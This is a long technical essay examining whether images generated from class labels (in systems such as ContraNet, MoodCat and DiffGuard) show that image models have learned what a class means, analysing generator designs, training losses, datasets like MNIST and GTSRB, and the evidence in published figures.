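# Label-conditioned images as evidence that a model has learned what a class means

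## The visual test and the claims it is meant to support

Label-conditioned images are pictures that a machine-learning model generates for a given class label, such as "7", "STOP" or "bird". Since at least 2006, researchers have used them to check what a model has learned. They supply a label and, if the resulting picture is recognisable, take it as evidence that the model has learned what the class means. The check takes little effort and is easily convincing, since anyone can see whether a picture shows a seven. It is harder to say what the picture is evidence for, which depends on the model and the kind of learning in question.

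In *What You See is Not What the Network Infers*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022) gave an image generator photographs of traffic signs, each with a label they had chosen. With the label "STOP", the generator turned a photograph into a picture resembling a stop sign. The labels "Yield" and "No Entry" turned the same photograph into other signs, and the photograph's own label produced something close to the original. Yang and colleagues concluded that the meaning of the output is "faithful to the conditional label", which is the label they supplied. Researchers in this field usually use "meaning", or "class semantics", to refer to the content by which people recognise a class. For a stop sign, that content is the eight sides, the red background and the word "STOP".

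### Classifiers, generators and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an image and returns a class label from a fixed list. Engineers train it on images that people have labelled, adjusting its weights until its labels match the ones people gave. The wording of the labels plays no part in training. In *Deep Semantic Hashing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Qiu, Yao and colleagues (2017) write each label as a row of zeros with a one in the position for its class, and other systems do much the same. "STOP" is therefore a position in a list, and any connection between that position and red octagons has to come from the training images.

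A conditional generator does the reverse of a classifier. It takes a label, along with either random numbers (noise) or a code for an input image, and returns an image. The noise makes images generated from the same label, such as the digit seven, differ from each other. ContraNet, which Yang and colleagues built, uses a code for the input photograph. This code is meant to carry over the photograph's colours and textures.

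They trained their generator as part of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design in which two networks train against each other. In the basic version the generator turns noise into an image. The discriminator receives either that image or a real one from the training set, and outputs the probability that it is real. In the notation of Odena, Olah and Shlens (2017), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, training the discriminator means making this quantity as large as possible:

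L = E[log P(S = real | X_real)] + E[log P(S = fake | X_fake)]

Here S is the source of an image, X_real and X_fake are real and generated images, and E is an average over many of them. Training the generator pushes the second term down, which makes its images harder to tell from real ones. To make the design class-conditional, engineers give the label to the generator, and either give it to the discriminator too or train the discriminator to predict it from the image. The objective then rewards images that look like the training images with that label, so a convincing image of a bird no longer passes under the label "ship". The dispute is over whether this amounts to learning what the label means.

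An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it while people see no change of class. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels a sign about vehicles over 3.5 tonnes, then labels an almost identical copy "speed limit 80 km/h". ContraNet detects such copies by generating an image from the input and the classifier's label, then flagging the input if the two images look different. This only requires a generator whose output follows the label. Such a detector could work well even if the classifier recognised signs by features that no person would think of, so good detection rates are weak evidence about what the classifier has learned.

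### The datasets

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, all greyscale and 28 pixels square. It is old and easy, but researchers still use it to test label-conditioned generation. *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models* (2026) includes digits generated by label, using diffusion models instead of the GANs of earlier work. Diffusion models turn noise into an image over many small steps. The paper scores the generated digits by comparing their statistics with those of real images.

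The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Yang and colleagues trained on 35,288 of the photographs and tested on 12,630. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, split equally among ten classes, which *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) lists as airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is only 32 pixels square, so even a real photograph of a bird may show little more than a coloured shape with a beak.

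ImageNet is much larger. Its competition version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, some as narrow as a single breed of dog. Many studies of generated images use a subset. Yang and colleagues merged ImageNet classes of similar meaning into ten broad ones, with 5,000 images each at 256 by 256 pixels. Merging makes the visual test easier to pass, because a picture only has to look like a bird, not specifically a goldfinch. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ContraNet has difficulty with classes that resemble each other, such as ImageNet's hundred-odd types of dog.

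The datasets also differ in how precisely their classes are defined. Regulations specify the design of a stop sign, so a viewer can check a generated one feature by feature, but no such specification exists for "bird".

### Label control, class content and use in classification

Researchers use label-conditioned images to support claims of different strengths. The weakest is label control, the claim that changing the label changes the class the image appears to show. The natural test is a label swap, which changes only the label and keeps the input image or the noise fixed. If the image still showed the old class, or showed nothing recognisable, that would be evidence against label control.

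How often this happens matters as much as whether it can happen, and a page of samples is a poor guide to frequency. Odena and colleagues display handsome pictures from five ImageNet classes, among them a monarch butterfly and a grey whale, and their caption frankly adds that the classes "are not representative". When they ran a separate, already trained classifier over samples from all 1,000 classes, it gave the intended label to 10.1% of them, against 81% for real training images at the same resolution. Blind guessing would have scored 0.1%, so the label clearly had some hold on the image. It was a much looser hold than the butterfly suggests. (A classifier may also fail on a picture that a person would recognise, so the 10.1% is not a clean measure either.)

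Class content is a stronger claim: that the model has learned the features that make something a member of the class. Red octagons with a scribble where the letters belong would count against it, even if the model produced them every time the label was "STOP" and never otherwise. So would a generator that stored one training image per class and returned it whenever it was given that label. Odena and colleagues point out that such a generator would do very well on their classifier test, which is why they also measured how much the samples within a class vary.

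*Scaling Non-Parametric Sampling with Representation* (2025) provides a less artificial case. It describes a way of building images out of patches retrieved from the training set. In the class-conditional variant, the label restricts the search to patches from the target class, and the method produces MNIST digits of that class. The label controls the picture by determining which patches can be used, but people had already separated the 4s from the 9s when they labelled the data, so it is hard to say that the sampler has learned the difference. One could reply that a labelled set of nines is itself a way of storing the features of a nine, and the claim as researchers usually put it is too loose to rule that out.

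The strongest claim is that a classifier relies on this content when it labels real images. Evidence against it has to come from real images, by showing that the labels stay the same when the supposed content is removed, or that they change when something else is altered and the content is left alone.

Label control can hold even when use in classification fails, as an invented example shows. Suppose a dataset contains only two kinds of sign, the red octagonal stop sign and the round blue "ahead only" sign. A classifier that compares only the amounts of red and blue will label nearly every photograph correctly, but it would also label a red delivery van "STOP" because it ignores shape and lettering. A conditional generator trained on the same photographs may well draw perfect octagons, lettering included, whenever it receives "STOP". Every label swap would then succeed, and looking at the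 generated signs would not reveal the classifier's failure.

In *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025) generated images that ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, labels "goldfish". The images were mostly orange, often with a small dark spot like an eye. The researchers then used real photographs to test whether the classifier relies on orange to recognise goldfish. Of 50 goldfish photographs, ResNet50 labelled 48 correctly in colour and 34 in greyscale. It labelled 31 correctly with the red and blue channels swapped, and 46 with green and blue swapped, which leaves red unchanged. Greyscale made no difference for zebras, with 48 of 50 photographs labelled correctly either way.

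The classifier evidently relies a good deal on colour to recognise goldfish. But 34 correct answers without any colour mean that it also uses something else. The orange pictures do not show what that is, though it might be the bowl or the outline of the fish.

### Which model the pictures are about

Much of the confusion arises because "the model" can mean either the generator or the classifier. In ContraNet these are separately trained networks, and the classifier passes only its predicted label to the generator. Yang and colleagues set the labels by hand for the pictures of swapped traffic signs, so the classifier contributed nothing to them.

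Other versions of the test tie generation and classification more closely. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006), an early example, used a single network for both. It has ten label units, one per digit, connected to its upper layers. To generate a digit, one switches on its label unit, lets the upper layers settle over many rounds of random updates, and passes the result down to the pixels. To recognise a digit, one starts from an image and works up to the labels, which gave an error rate of 1.25% on the MNIST test set. On the University of Toronto's page *Explanation of the digit movies*, visitors can click on a label to watch the network produce that digit, or on an image to watch it recognise one. Because the same upper layers serve both directions, a picture from this network is more direct evidence of how it classifies than a picture from ContraNet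 is, though the connections leading up from the image differ from those leading down to it.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did without a generator altogether. They took a trained ImageNet classifier, started from a blank image, and adjusted the pixels to make the following quantity as large as they could:

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

S_c(I) is the classifier's score for class c on image I, and the second term, weighted by λ, penalises extreme pixel values. Everything in such an image comes from the classifier and the penalty, and "the model" here can only mean the classifier.

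In *Classify and Generate*, Gopalakrishnan, Singh and colleagues (2020) first trained a classifier, then trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct an image from the classifier's internal representation of it. This is an intermediate case, because the pictures start from much more of the classifier than its final label. They found that deeper classifiers were more accurate but had sparser representations, from which the decoder could recover less. For CIFAR-10 they chose the classifier that gave the smallest decoding error, so a more accurate one might have given worse pictures.

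### How papers word the inference

Authors rarely say which of these claims they are making. Qiu and colleagues, who wanted generated images as training material for an image search system, set real CIFAR-10 photographs beside generated ones and described the generated ones as "plausible and semantically relevant to each class". They support this description only with the pictures, and give no count of failures or ratings from a panel of viewers. It reads most naturally as a claim of label control, perhaps with some class content. Their search results are firmer evidence. These tended to improve as generated images replaced real ones in training, which would be odd if the generated images carried little information about their classes. Neither the pictures nor the search results are evidence about what a classifier uses.

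Hinton and colleagues went further, presenting their generated digits in a section headed "Looking into the Mind of a Neural Network" and insisting that they did not intend "mind" as a metaphor. They also listed among the advantages of generative models that it is "easy to see what the network has learned". They had better grounds than most for talking this way, because the same network both classified and generated the digits. Simonyan and colleagues similarly wrote that their images visualise "the notion of the class, captured by a ConvNet" (a convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier at the time), and these images also came from the classifier itself.

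Yang and colleagues make different claims about their images in different parts of the paper. Under the larger sets of samples in the appendix, they write that the semantic content is "significantly dependent on the given label", which claims only label control. Under the traffic signs, they write that the meaning is faithful to the label, which sounds like a claim about class content. The overview of the method describes ContraNet as projecting the classifier's own features back into image space, and the conclusion contrasts what an image means "in human eyes" with its features "in DNN's eyes", where the DNN (deep neural network) is the classifier. These last two passages treat the images as evidence about the classifier, which did not generate them.

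Some recent work does not allow for the distinction. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) lists the ten class labels of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 as "semantic variables", alongside facial attributes such as smiling or black hair. This convention is harmless in a paper that needs a measurable stand-in for meaning. Applied to label-conditioned images, it would make any picture with the right apparent class semantically correct by definition, including the octagon with a scribble on it.

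## How a class label is turned into an image

ContraNet generates an image from a label and a photograph. If the photograph alone determines what the image shows, a convincing stop sign under the label "STOP" is no evidence that the generator has learned anything about stop signs as a class, because it may have copied the sign from the photograph. How much the label and the photograph each contribute depends on the network's design and training objective.

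ContraNet produces a picture in three steps. An encoder E compresses the photograph x into a latent code z, which is a short list of numbers. The classifier C returns a label y for the same photograph. The generator G takes the code and the label and returns a new image x′:

z = E(x),  y = C(x),  x′ = G(z, y)

A label swap changes y and leaves z as it is.

Yang and colleagues' encoder for 32-pixel images has four convolutional layers followed by a linear layer. The first three convolutional layers each halve the image's width and height and increase the number of features at each position. The fourth reduces the remaining 4 × 4 grid to a single position with 80 numbers, which the linear layer turns into the code z. A colour image of this size has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 × 3), so the code is about 38 times shorter. The code is meant to carry only colours and textures, but image classifiers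 use the same kinds of layer, and nothing in the encoder's design prevents it from recording the shape of a sign or the number printed on it.

A generator can work without the code. *Synthesize then Compare* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) checks the output of segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel of a scene. Its generator receives only the resulting map of classes, so nothing else about the photograph can reach the generated image. However, a generated street may differ in style from the real one, which makes a simple pixel-by-pixel comparison inaccurate.

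A single label specifies much less of an image than a map does. *MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021), which contains the first version of ContraNet, gives the example of a photograph of a red bird flying in a blue sky. Given only the label "bird", a generator might return a yellow bird standing on a green tree. A detector that compared the two images would then raise an alarm even though the label was right. The code prevents this by making the generated picture depend on the photograph, but this also makes the picture harder to interpret.

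### Conditional batch normalisation

The label acts on the generator through its normalisation layers. Ordinary batch normalisation takes one feature, subtracts the feature's mean over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In conditional batch normalisation, the label selects the scale and the shift:

h′ = γ_y · (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β_y

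Here h is the feature's value at one position in the image, μ and σ² are its mean and variance over the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale and shift for label y are γ_y and β_y.

In a hypothetical example, a feature with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 has a value of 6 at one position, which normalises to 1. If the label "STOP" selects a scale of 1.5 and a shift of 0.5, the output is 2. If "Ahead only" selects a scale of 0.2 and a shift of −1, the output is −0.8. The next operation in ContraNet's generator replaces negative values with zero, so the feature's value at that position stays at 2 under "STOP" but becomes 0 under "Ahead only".

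Each label has one scale and one shift per feature, which apply at every position. They can therefore only strengthen or weaken a feature everywhere at once, and cannot place an edge in a particular corner. The convolutional layers that follow combine the resulting features into shapes.

Conditional batch normalisation can control many classes. In *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, Miyato and Koyama (2018) used it to train a generator on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then held the noise input fixed and moved the normalisation parameters gradually from one class to the next. The picture changed from a geyser to a Tibetan terrier, then to a mushroom and a robin. The noise was random and carried no class information, so the label must have determined which class appeared. We can't make the same inference for ContraNet, because its code comes from a photograph and may carry information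 about the class.

Yang and colleagues chose this technique because a label that enters only at the first layer has less influence on the later ones. They wanted the code z to reach the later layers too, so they cut it into slices and distributed these among the generator's blocks, following BigGAN, a large image generator from 2019. In BigGAN, the scales γ and shifts β depend on both the label and a slice of z.

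### The projection discriminator

The discriminator also receives the label. Earlier designs mostly appended the label to the image or to its features and left the network to work out the connection. Miyato and Koyama instead started from the score that an ideal discriminator would give. With q for the distribution of real images and labels and p for that of generated ones, the ideal score splits into two parts:

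log [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] = log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)] + log [q(x) / p(x)]

The first part measures how well the label fits the image, and the second measures how realistic the image is whatever its label. If the label probabilities have the form that the last layer of an ordinary classifier gives them, the score simplifies to

D(x, y) = v_y · φ(x) + ψ(φ(x))

φ(x) is a list of features that the discriminator extracts from the image, and v_y is a learned list of the same length for label y, known as its embedding. Their inner product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function ψ scores realism without the label. Suppose φ(x) is (2, 1), the embedding of "STOP" is (1, 0.5) and that of "Yield" is (−1, 0.5). The inner products are 2.5 and −1.5, so the same picture scores four points lower under "Yield".

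Miyato and Koyama compared projection with concatenation on ImageNet, keeping the rest of the network the same. They measured the distance between the statistics of real and generated images within each class, where lower is better. It was 141.2 with concatenation and 103.1 with projection. The design of Odena and colleagues, in which the discriminator has to predict the label, scored 260.0 even at its best point in training. By the end, its generator could produce only one image for most classes, so the label still controlled the output but the images showed very little of what each class contains. Miyato and Koyama suspect that an auxiliary classifier encourages images that are easy to classify rather than images that show the real variety in a class.

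Many later models adopted projection. *GANs Conditioning Methods* (2024), a survey mainly about how GANs receive their conditions, lists the StyleGAN family among them. Why projection helps is less settled, and Miyato and Koyama admit that its effect on the generator's training is "a little unclear".

### What the losses reward

Yang and colleagues train the encoder and generator together to reduce a sum of four terms:

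L = L_KL + ℓ2 + SSIM + L_G

The ℓ2 term is the squared difference between the pixels of x and x′, and it rewards an exact copy. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, so it rewards keeping the photograph's structure. (SSIM rises as two images become more alike, so it has to enter the sum with its sign reversed, though the published equation shows a plain plus.)

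L_G is the adversarial loss, max(0, 1 − D(x′, y)). It is zero when the discriminator scores the generated image at least 1 for its label, so minimizing it favors images that look like real members of the class. The discriminator trains on the opposing objective, which favors scores of at least 1 for real images and at most −1 for generated ones.

L_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal one. As is usual with this term, the encoder sets a mean μ_j and a variance σ_j² for each number in the code, and training draws the number at random from that distribution. Summed over the 80 numbers, the term is

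L_KL = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²)

L_KL is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, in which case the code is pure noise. The term's direct effect is to limit how much the code can represent, so it is odd that Yang and colleagues describe it as making the code "representative enough". The reconstruction terms have the opposite effect, and the code ends up holding whatever information reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to L_KL.

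Throughout this first phase every photograph comes with its own label. Mismatched labels appear only in the second phase, when Yang and colleagues hold the encoder and generator fixed and train an auxiliary discriminator, D_aux. Its input is the difference image x − x′. For each photograph it receives one difference made with the matched label y and another made with a mismatched label y′:

L_aux = max(0, 1 − D_aux(x − G(z, y), y)) + max(0, 1 + D_aux(x − G(z, y′), y))

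This rewards scores of at least 1 for matched differences and at most −1 for mismatched ones. In the third phase they freeze D_aux, add L_aux to the generator's losses and resume training. They say they wanted a closer reconstruction under the right label. The group's code page, cure-lab's *ContraNet*, marks the auxiliary discriminator as optional, but skipping it leaves a generator that was never trained with mismatched labels.

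The remaining training leaves the generator alone. It produces the networks that compare x with x′ and decide whether to reject the input.

### How the generator could ignore the label

A generator that starts from random noise can learn the class only from the label, and the discriminator penalises it for drawing the wrong one. ContraNet's generator also receives the code z, which may reveal the class. If z reveals that the photograph shows a stop sign, the generator can reconstruct the photograph from z alone. This satisfies the squared error and SSIM terms, and the discriminator has no reason to give a low score because it receives a realistic stop sign with the label "STOP". A generator that ignored the label y could therefore do as well on these three terms as one that used it.

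According to the 2021 paper, the discriminator "makes the generator not ignore the class condition". This is right for an ordinary conditional GAN, but the discriminator cannot guarantee it when the model has an encoder and uses matched labels throughout.

The code is only eighty numbers long, which is short for a photograph, but it has ample room for the class, because specifying one of 43 traffic signs takes fewer than six bits. Recording the class is also useful, because getting it wrong would make many pixels wrong at once.

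The KL term gives some protection against the code carrying the class. As long as the generator uses the label, the code need not repeat the class, and leaving it out would lower L_KL by up to about 3.8 (the natural logarithm of 43) without harming the reconstruction. This reduction is small, and whether it matters depends on the relative weights of the losses, which the equation does not give. The KL term also draws the codes of all photographs towards the same distribution. A code from a "Yield" photograph may then resemble the codes of some stop signs, from which the generator has learned to draw a stop sign when the label is "STOP". This is probably why label swaps can work without any training on them.

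Conditional batch normalisation helps by supplying the label to every block. Early in training, when the code is still uninformative, the label is probably the easiest way to identify the class. But the code also reaches the later layers, so this advantage may not last.

The auxiliary loss is the one term that directly penalises a generator for ignoring the label. In that case the matched and mismatched pictures would be identical, and so would the two difference images. D_aux would give both the same score s, and

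max(0, 1 − s) + max(0, 1 + s) ≥ 2

for every value of s. A generator that responds to the label can bring the loss down to zero.

However, this loss does not require the mismatched picture to show the class of y′. D_aux receives only the difference image and the photograph's true label, so the generator could satisfy this loss by spoiling the picture in some recognisable way. The main discriminator could penalise a spoiled picture, but the published algorithm never gives it the mismatched ones. None of the generator's losses therefore rewards a convincing stop sign when the photograph shows some other sign. The auxiliary loss might even favour keeping the class in the code, because the generator needs information about the true class to spoil pictures only when the label is wrong.

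No term in the training loss explicitly removes class information from z. A designer could add one by training a small classifier to predict y from z and penalising the encoder whenever the prediction succeeds. Without the penalty, the same classifier would test how much class information z contains.

An image generated with a swapped label is therefore better evidence than a reconstruction. In a reconstruction the label is correct, so the generator may have copied the class from the code. But if a photograph of a blue "Ahead only" sign yields a red octagon under the label "STOP", the octagon cannot have come from the photograph. The published swaps do change the sign, so the generator is at least not ignoring the label in those cases. Swaps between similar classes are weaker evidence. Turning a 30 km/h limit into an 80 km/h limit requires only a new digit, and the code may supply the red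 ring and white background.

### MixDefense and the unfaithful reconstruction

Yang and colleagues had already combined an encoder, conditional batch normalisation and a projection discriminator in MixDefense (2021). MixDefense had no auxiliary discriminator, and its adversarial loss trained only the generator, whereas the adversarial loss in ContraNet (2022) also trains the encoder. For CIFAR-10, the encoder shrank from 3.81 million parameters in MixDefense to 0.99 million in ContraNet, while the generator grew from 4.3 million to 9.42 million.

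The researchers also changed what they expected from a wrong label. In 2021 they wrote that the reconstruction "would not be faithful", because the model had never seen such a pair of image and label in training. That reason implies the picture would be flawed, but not how. It might be blurred, or half one sign and half another. By 2022 they expected the picture to "conform to the wrong label whenever possible", a much stronger prediction that was still about pairs the model hadn't been trained on.

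A detector works whether the network produces a smear or a stop sign, since both differ from a photograph of a "Yield" sign. But a smear is much weaker evidence that the network has learned what a class means. It shows only that the network was given an unfamiliar combination, which could happen even if it had learned little about either class.

ContraNet still relies partly on the older expectation. One of its rejection tests is a network that takes only the generated picture as input, not the photograph. Yang and colleagues trained it to accept pictures made with matched labels and reject those made with mismatched ones, reasoning that a contradiction makes the picture "unrealistic" and "of poor quality". This test would fail if every swap produced a perfect sign of the new class, so the detector benefits from flaws that would count against the generator in a visual test.

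### MoodCat and the masked photograph

The same group's 2022 system, MoodCat, is designed to detect out-of-distribution images, which belong to none of the classes a classifier knows. A traffic-sign classifier given a photograph of a car must still return one of its labels, perhaps "STOP". MoodCat's generator then redraws the photograph to match that label, and a large difference between the two images suggests that the original is out-of-distribution.

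Yang, Gao and Xu argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking* that too much information from the photograph can degrade the generated picture when the photograph and the label conflict. Their method, MoodCat, therefore hides a random part of the photograph before encoding it, with a masking ratio between 0.1 and 0.3. The generator has to fill the gap, and the label is supposed to determine what goes there. They kept the KL term and conditional batch normalisation, and replaced the discriminator with one that also marks which pixels look fake.

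Masking reduces the leakage of class information but does not eliminate it, because most of the photograph remains visible. The method depends on the visible parts. Yang and colleagues expect a clue such as "wings of a bird or paws of a dog" to survive, so that the generator can restore an ordinary photograph faithfully. But the generator can also infer from the wings that the photograph shows a bird, regardless of the label.

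The group tested the benefit of masking by training and running MoodCat with and without it. They measured AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random outlier as more suspicious than a random normal image, so guessing scores 50%. MoodCat scored 90.79% without masks, 91.78% with masks in both training and use, and 91.52% when it trained with masks but received whole photographs in use. Most of this small gain therefore came from training with masks. That fits the group's other explanation, that masking works as data augmentation and improves the encoder, at least as well as it fits the idea that masking leaves more room for the label.

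Removing the label had a much larger effect. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AUROC fell from 89.57% to 63.62%. When the datasets were swapped, it fell from 87.76% to 52.48%, barely better than guessing. Yang and colleagues' detector depends on its label, although a generator that merely distorted mismatched photographs could produce a similar drop.

### DiffGuard and the pre-trained generator

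MoodCat did not scale to ImageNet. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DiffGuard*, attribute this to the difficulty of training a conditional GAN on two conditions that may conflict. Their system instead uses existing pre-trained diffusion models without further training.

DiffGuard starts from a noise-like image the same size as the photograph, rather than an 80-number code. It makes this image from the photograph by running the diffusion process in reverse, a method known as DDIM inversion. Ordinary denoising turns the noise-like image back into approximately the original photograph, so it contains nearly everything about the photograph, including its class. The label has to change the picture despite this information, and the user sets how strongly the label acts.

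One way to apply the label is classifier-free guidance, which needs a diffusion model trained both with and without labels. At each step the model estimates the noise to remove, and DiffGuard combines two such estimates:

ε̃ = ε(x_t, ∅) + ω [ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

x_t is the partly denoised image, y is the label and ∅ stands for no label. With ω = 0 the label has no effect, and with ω = 1 the result is the model's ordinary estimate for that label. Larger values exaggerate the difference the label makes. Gao and colleagues call this setting a "double-edged sword", since a weak setting leaves outliers unchanged and a strong one distorts normal photographs as well. They limit the damage by applying the label only to the regions that contributed most to the classifier's decision, and reconstruct the rest of the photograph as it was.

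The other way is classifier guidance. The diffusion model does not use labels, and a classifier's gradients push each step towards an image that the classifier would label y. The usual method uses a classifier trained on noisy images. Gao and colleagues found that this classifier disagreed with ResNet50, the classifier they wanted to protect, on nearly 35% of ImageNet validation images. They therefore used ResNet50's own gradients, so the protected classifier helps generate the image, which it does not do in ContraNet.

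ResNet50 performs poorly on noisy images, so DiffGuard first estimates the clean image at each step and calculates the gradient from that. It also cuts random patches out of the estimate, which makes the gradient sharper. Without either measure, the false label produced no visible change in the photograph, and the average AUROC over four sets of ImageNet outliers was 55.59%, compared with 76.64% for the full method. The generator returned its input almost regardless of the label, even though the diffusion model can produce excellent pictures.

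DiffGuard stops the inversion early, typically about three-fifths of the way to pure noise, because the classifier's guidance is no longer meaningful beyond that point. Stopping sooner preserves more of the photograph but reduces the label's effect on the image.

On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues also replaced the classifier's labels with ideal ones, giving each normal photograph its true label and each outlier a random one. AUROC rose from 90.88% to 98.43%. Part of this gain comes from correcting the classifier's mistakes on normal photographs. The random labels probably also made the task easier, since a real classifier tends to give an outlier the label of a similar class, and redrawing a wolf as a dog changes the image less than redrawing it as a truck.

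More recent work uses guided diffusion for a different purpose, to create artificial outliers. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steers the sampling process and does not redraw a given photograph under a classifier's label. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) starts from real photographs and controls the regions that carry the class separately from those that do not. ContraNet's encoder does not separate them, and its 80 numbers can mix a sign's colour with its class.

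## What the generated digits, signs and objects show

The labels Yang and colleagues chose to show partly determine how much a viewer can learn from ContraNet's pictures. Each row of their main display begins with a photograph of a traffic sign, followed by seven pictures that ContraNet generated from it, one using the sign's true label and the others using "No Vehicles", "STOP", "Yield", "Ahead Only", "Speed Limit" and "No Entry".

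The layout comes from MixDefense, where Yang and colleagues drew four test photographs at random and regenerated each one under its correct label and the same six fixed labels, for a total of 28 pictures. Some of the 24 pictures made under fixed labels may not be label swaps, because a fixed label can match the photograph's correct one.

The appendix of the ContraNet paper contains larger samples. For each of MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues took 64 random test images and regenerated all of them three times, first under their true labels, then under the dataset's first label, and then under its second. These two labels are 0 and 1 for the MNIST digits, "Speed limit 20" and "Speed limit 30" for the GTSRB signs, and "airplane" and "car" for CIFAR-10. The appendix also shows the same regenerations for IMAGENET10, their ten-class subset of ImageNet, with "truck" and "bird" as the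 two labels. The caption for these omits the number of photographs and how the researchers chose them.

Random sampling makes the appendix more convincing, because nobody could pick out the 64 inputs that worked best. But its fixed-label pictures cover only two of the ten classes in each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMAGENET10, and two of the 43 in GTSRB. The six labels in the main display bring the GTSRB total to eight at most. The two fixed labels can cover at most 84 of the 1,806 possible swaps from one GTSRB label to another (43 × 42). About a tenth of MNIST digits are already zeros, so roughly six of the 64 pictures generated under "0" are ordinary reconstructions rather than swaps.

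Yang and colleagues do not report asking raters to name the pictures without seeing the labels, and they give no recognition score for these displays. They also do not report a nearest-neighbour check, which would compare each generated image with the most similar training image to detect copies. Readers can judge the pictures only by eye, with the intended labels printed alongside.

### Digits

A recognisable digit proves very little by itself. MNIST digits are centred and roughly equal in size, so anyone can produce a readable seven by averaging all the training images of sevens, pixel by pixel:

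m_y = (1/n_y) Σ x_i

The sum runs over the n_y training images x_i that have the label y. Most of the averages, including the seven, are blurry but hard to mistake for another digit. The ten averages contain only 7,840 numbers (10 × 28 × 28). A generator that stored the averages and returned the one for the requested label would have perfect label control, and most of its pictures would be readable.

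It would also return 64 identical zeros, so variety among the pictures is more informative than whether each one is readable. But ContraNet's latent code could supply some of the variety, because it may record the slant and thickness of the input digit. A generator could apply these to a single stored outline and produce 64 different zeros. Differences in form, such as sevens with and without a crossbar or fours with open and closed tops, would be harder to explain this way. Zeros and ones have fewer such variants.

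They are also among the simplest digits. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) gives rules that describe digits in terms of lines, curves, circles, semicircles, right angles and crossings. A zero requires only a circle and a one only a line, whereas a five requires a line, a right angle and a semicircle. Six and nine have the same rule, a curve and a circle, because the vocabulary cannot express whether the circle is at the top or the bottom.

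So a model could have all the parts of a six and a nine without having learned how they differ. Swaps from six to nine would test this, unlike swaps to zero or one. The 64 reconstructions presumably include some sixes and nines, but their shapes may come from the code rather than the label.

### Traffic signs

Stop signs in one country follow a single design, and photographs of them differ mainly in lighting, angle, distance and blur. A generator could store one template for each of the 43 classes and adjust its brightness and sharpness to suit the input. This objection is weaker for signs than for digits. The official design defines a stop sign, so a model that stores it has arguably learned the class content. But the model may not have learned that the design has separate parts, such as a shape and a word.

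GTSRB also contains far fewer signs than photographs. Its training images come in tracks of 30, each showing one physical sign, and no sign appears in more than one track (*GTSRB dataset*). The frames in a track were recorded while driving past the sign (Stallkamp, 2011). Classes needed at least nine tracks to be included, so a class could contain as few as nine signs. The extended dataset has 51,840 images (Stallkamp, 2012), or 1,728 signs at 30 images per track. The 35,288 photographs Yang and colleagues trained on probably show 1,200 or 1,300 signs, or about 30 per class on average. That is still enough to learn a template, but the repetition makes it easier to memorise particular signs.

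The six labels in the main display mostly belong to signs that look very different, such as an octagon, an inverted triangle and a blue disc. The closest pair is "No Vehicles", an empty white disc with a red ring, and "Speed Limit", which adds a number. *GTSRB Visual Key* (Johns, 2025) lists eight separate speed-limit classes, from 20 to 120 km/h, but the heading does not give the speed. A viewer can therefore check that the picture has a red ring and a number, but not that the number is right, so an "80" generated for the 30 km/h class would look correct.

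The appendix specifies the speeds. "Speed limit 20" and "Speed limit 30" are classes 0 and 1 in Johns's list, and the signs differ in one numeral. Both sets of pictures start from the same 64 photographs, so ideally every 2 in one set would be a 3 in the other and little else would change. This makes the comparison the most demanding label test in the paper. It is also the easiest to misjudge, because each numeral is only a few pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Someone who reads "Speed limit 20" above a red ring with a smudged number may well see a 20. Mixing the two sets, removing the labels and asking people to read the numbers would test whether the numerals are legible without that hint.

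An experiment in MixDefense that looked for failures gives better evidence that labels control the generated signs. Yang and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs to make the generated picture as similar as possible to the altered photograph, whatever the label. They tried four labels, including "Speed limit 30" and "Priority road", and ten strengths of alteration, and the generated pictures still followed the label. They then adjusted the latent code directly, without a photograph, keeping the label fixed at 30 km/h, and still obtained 30 km/h signs.

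This result bears on the worry that the code might determine the class. If the code could easily override the label, adjusting it freely should have revealed that. But the researchers used a simple, single-step attack, and a more persistent search might have found codes that override the label. They also illustrate the result with only a handful of signs.

### Testing the parts of a sign

Dankworth and colleagues built an artificial dataset to test whether a model treats the shape of a stop sign and the word on it as separate things. Real photographs can't be used to test this because the two always occur together. The dataset has 7,227 sign images, each 64 pixels square. Every image combines one of five shapes, one of five colour schemes and a symbol, such as "STOP", a speed limit, a snowflake or roadworks, on a random background. Many of the combinations do not exist on any road, such as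 a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign or a yellow triangle with a 100 km/h limit.

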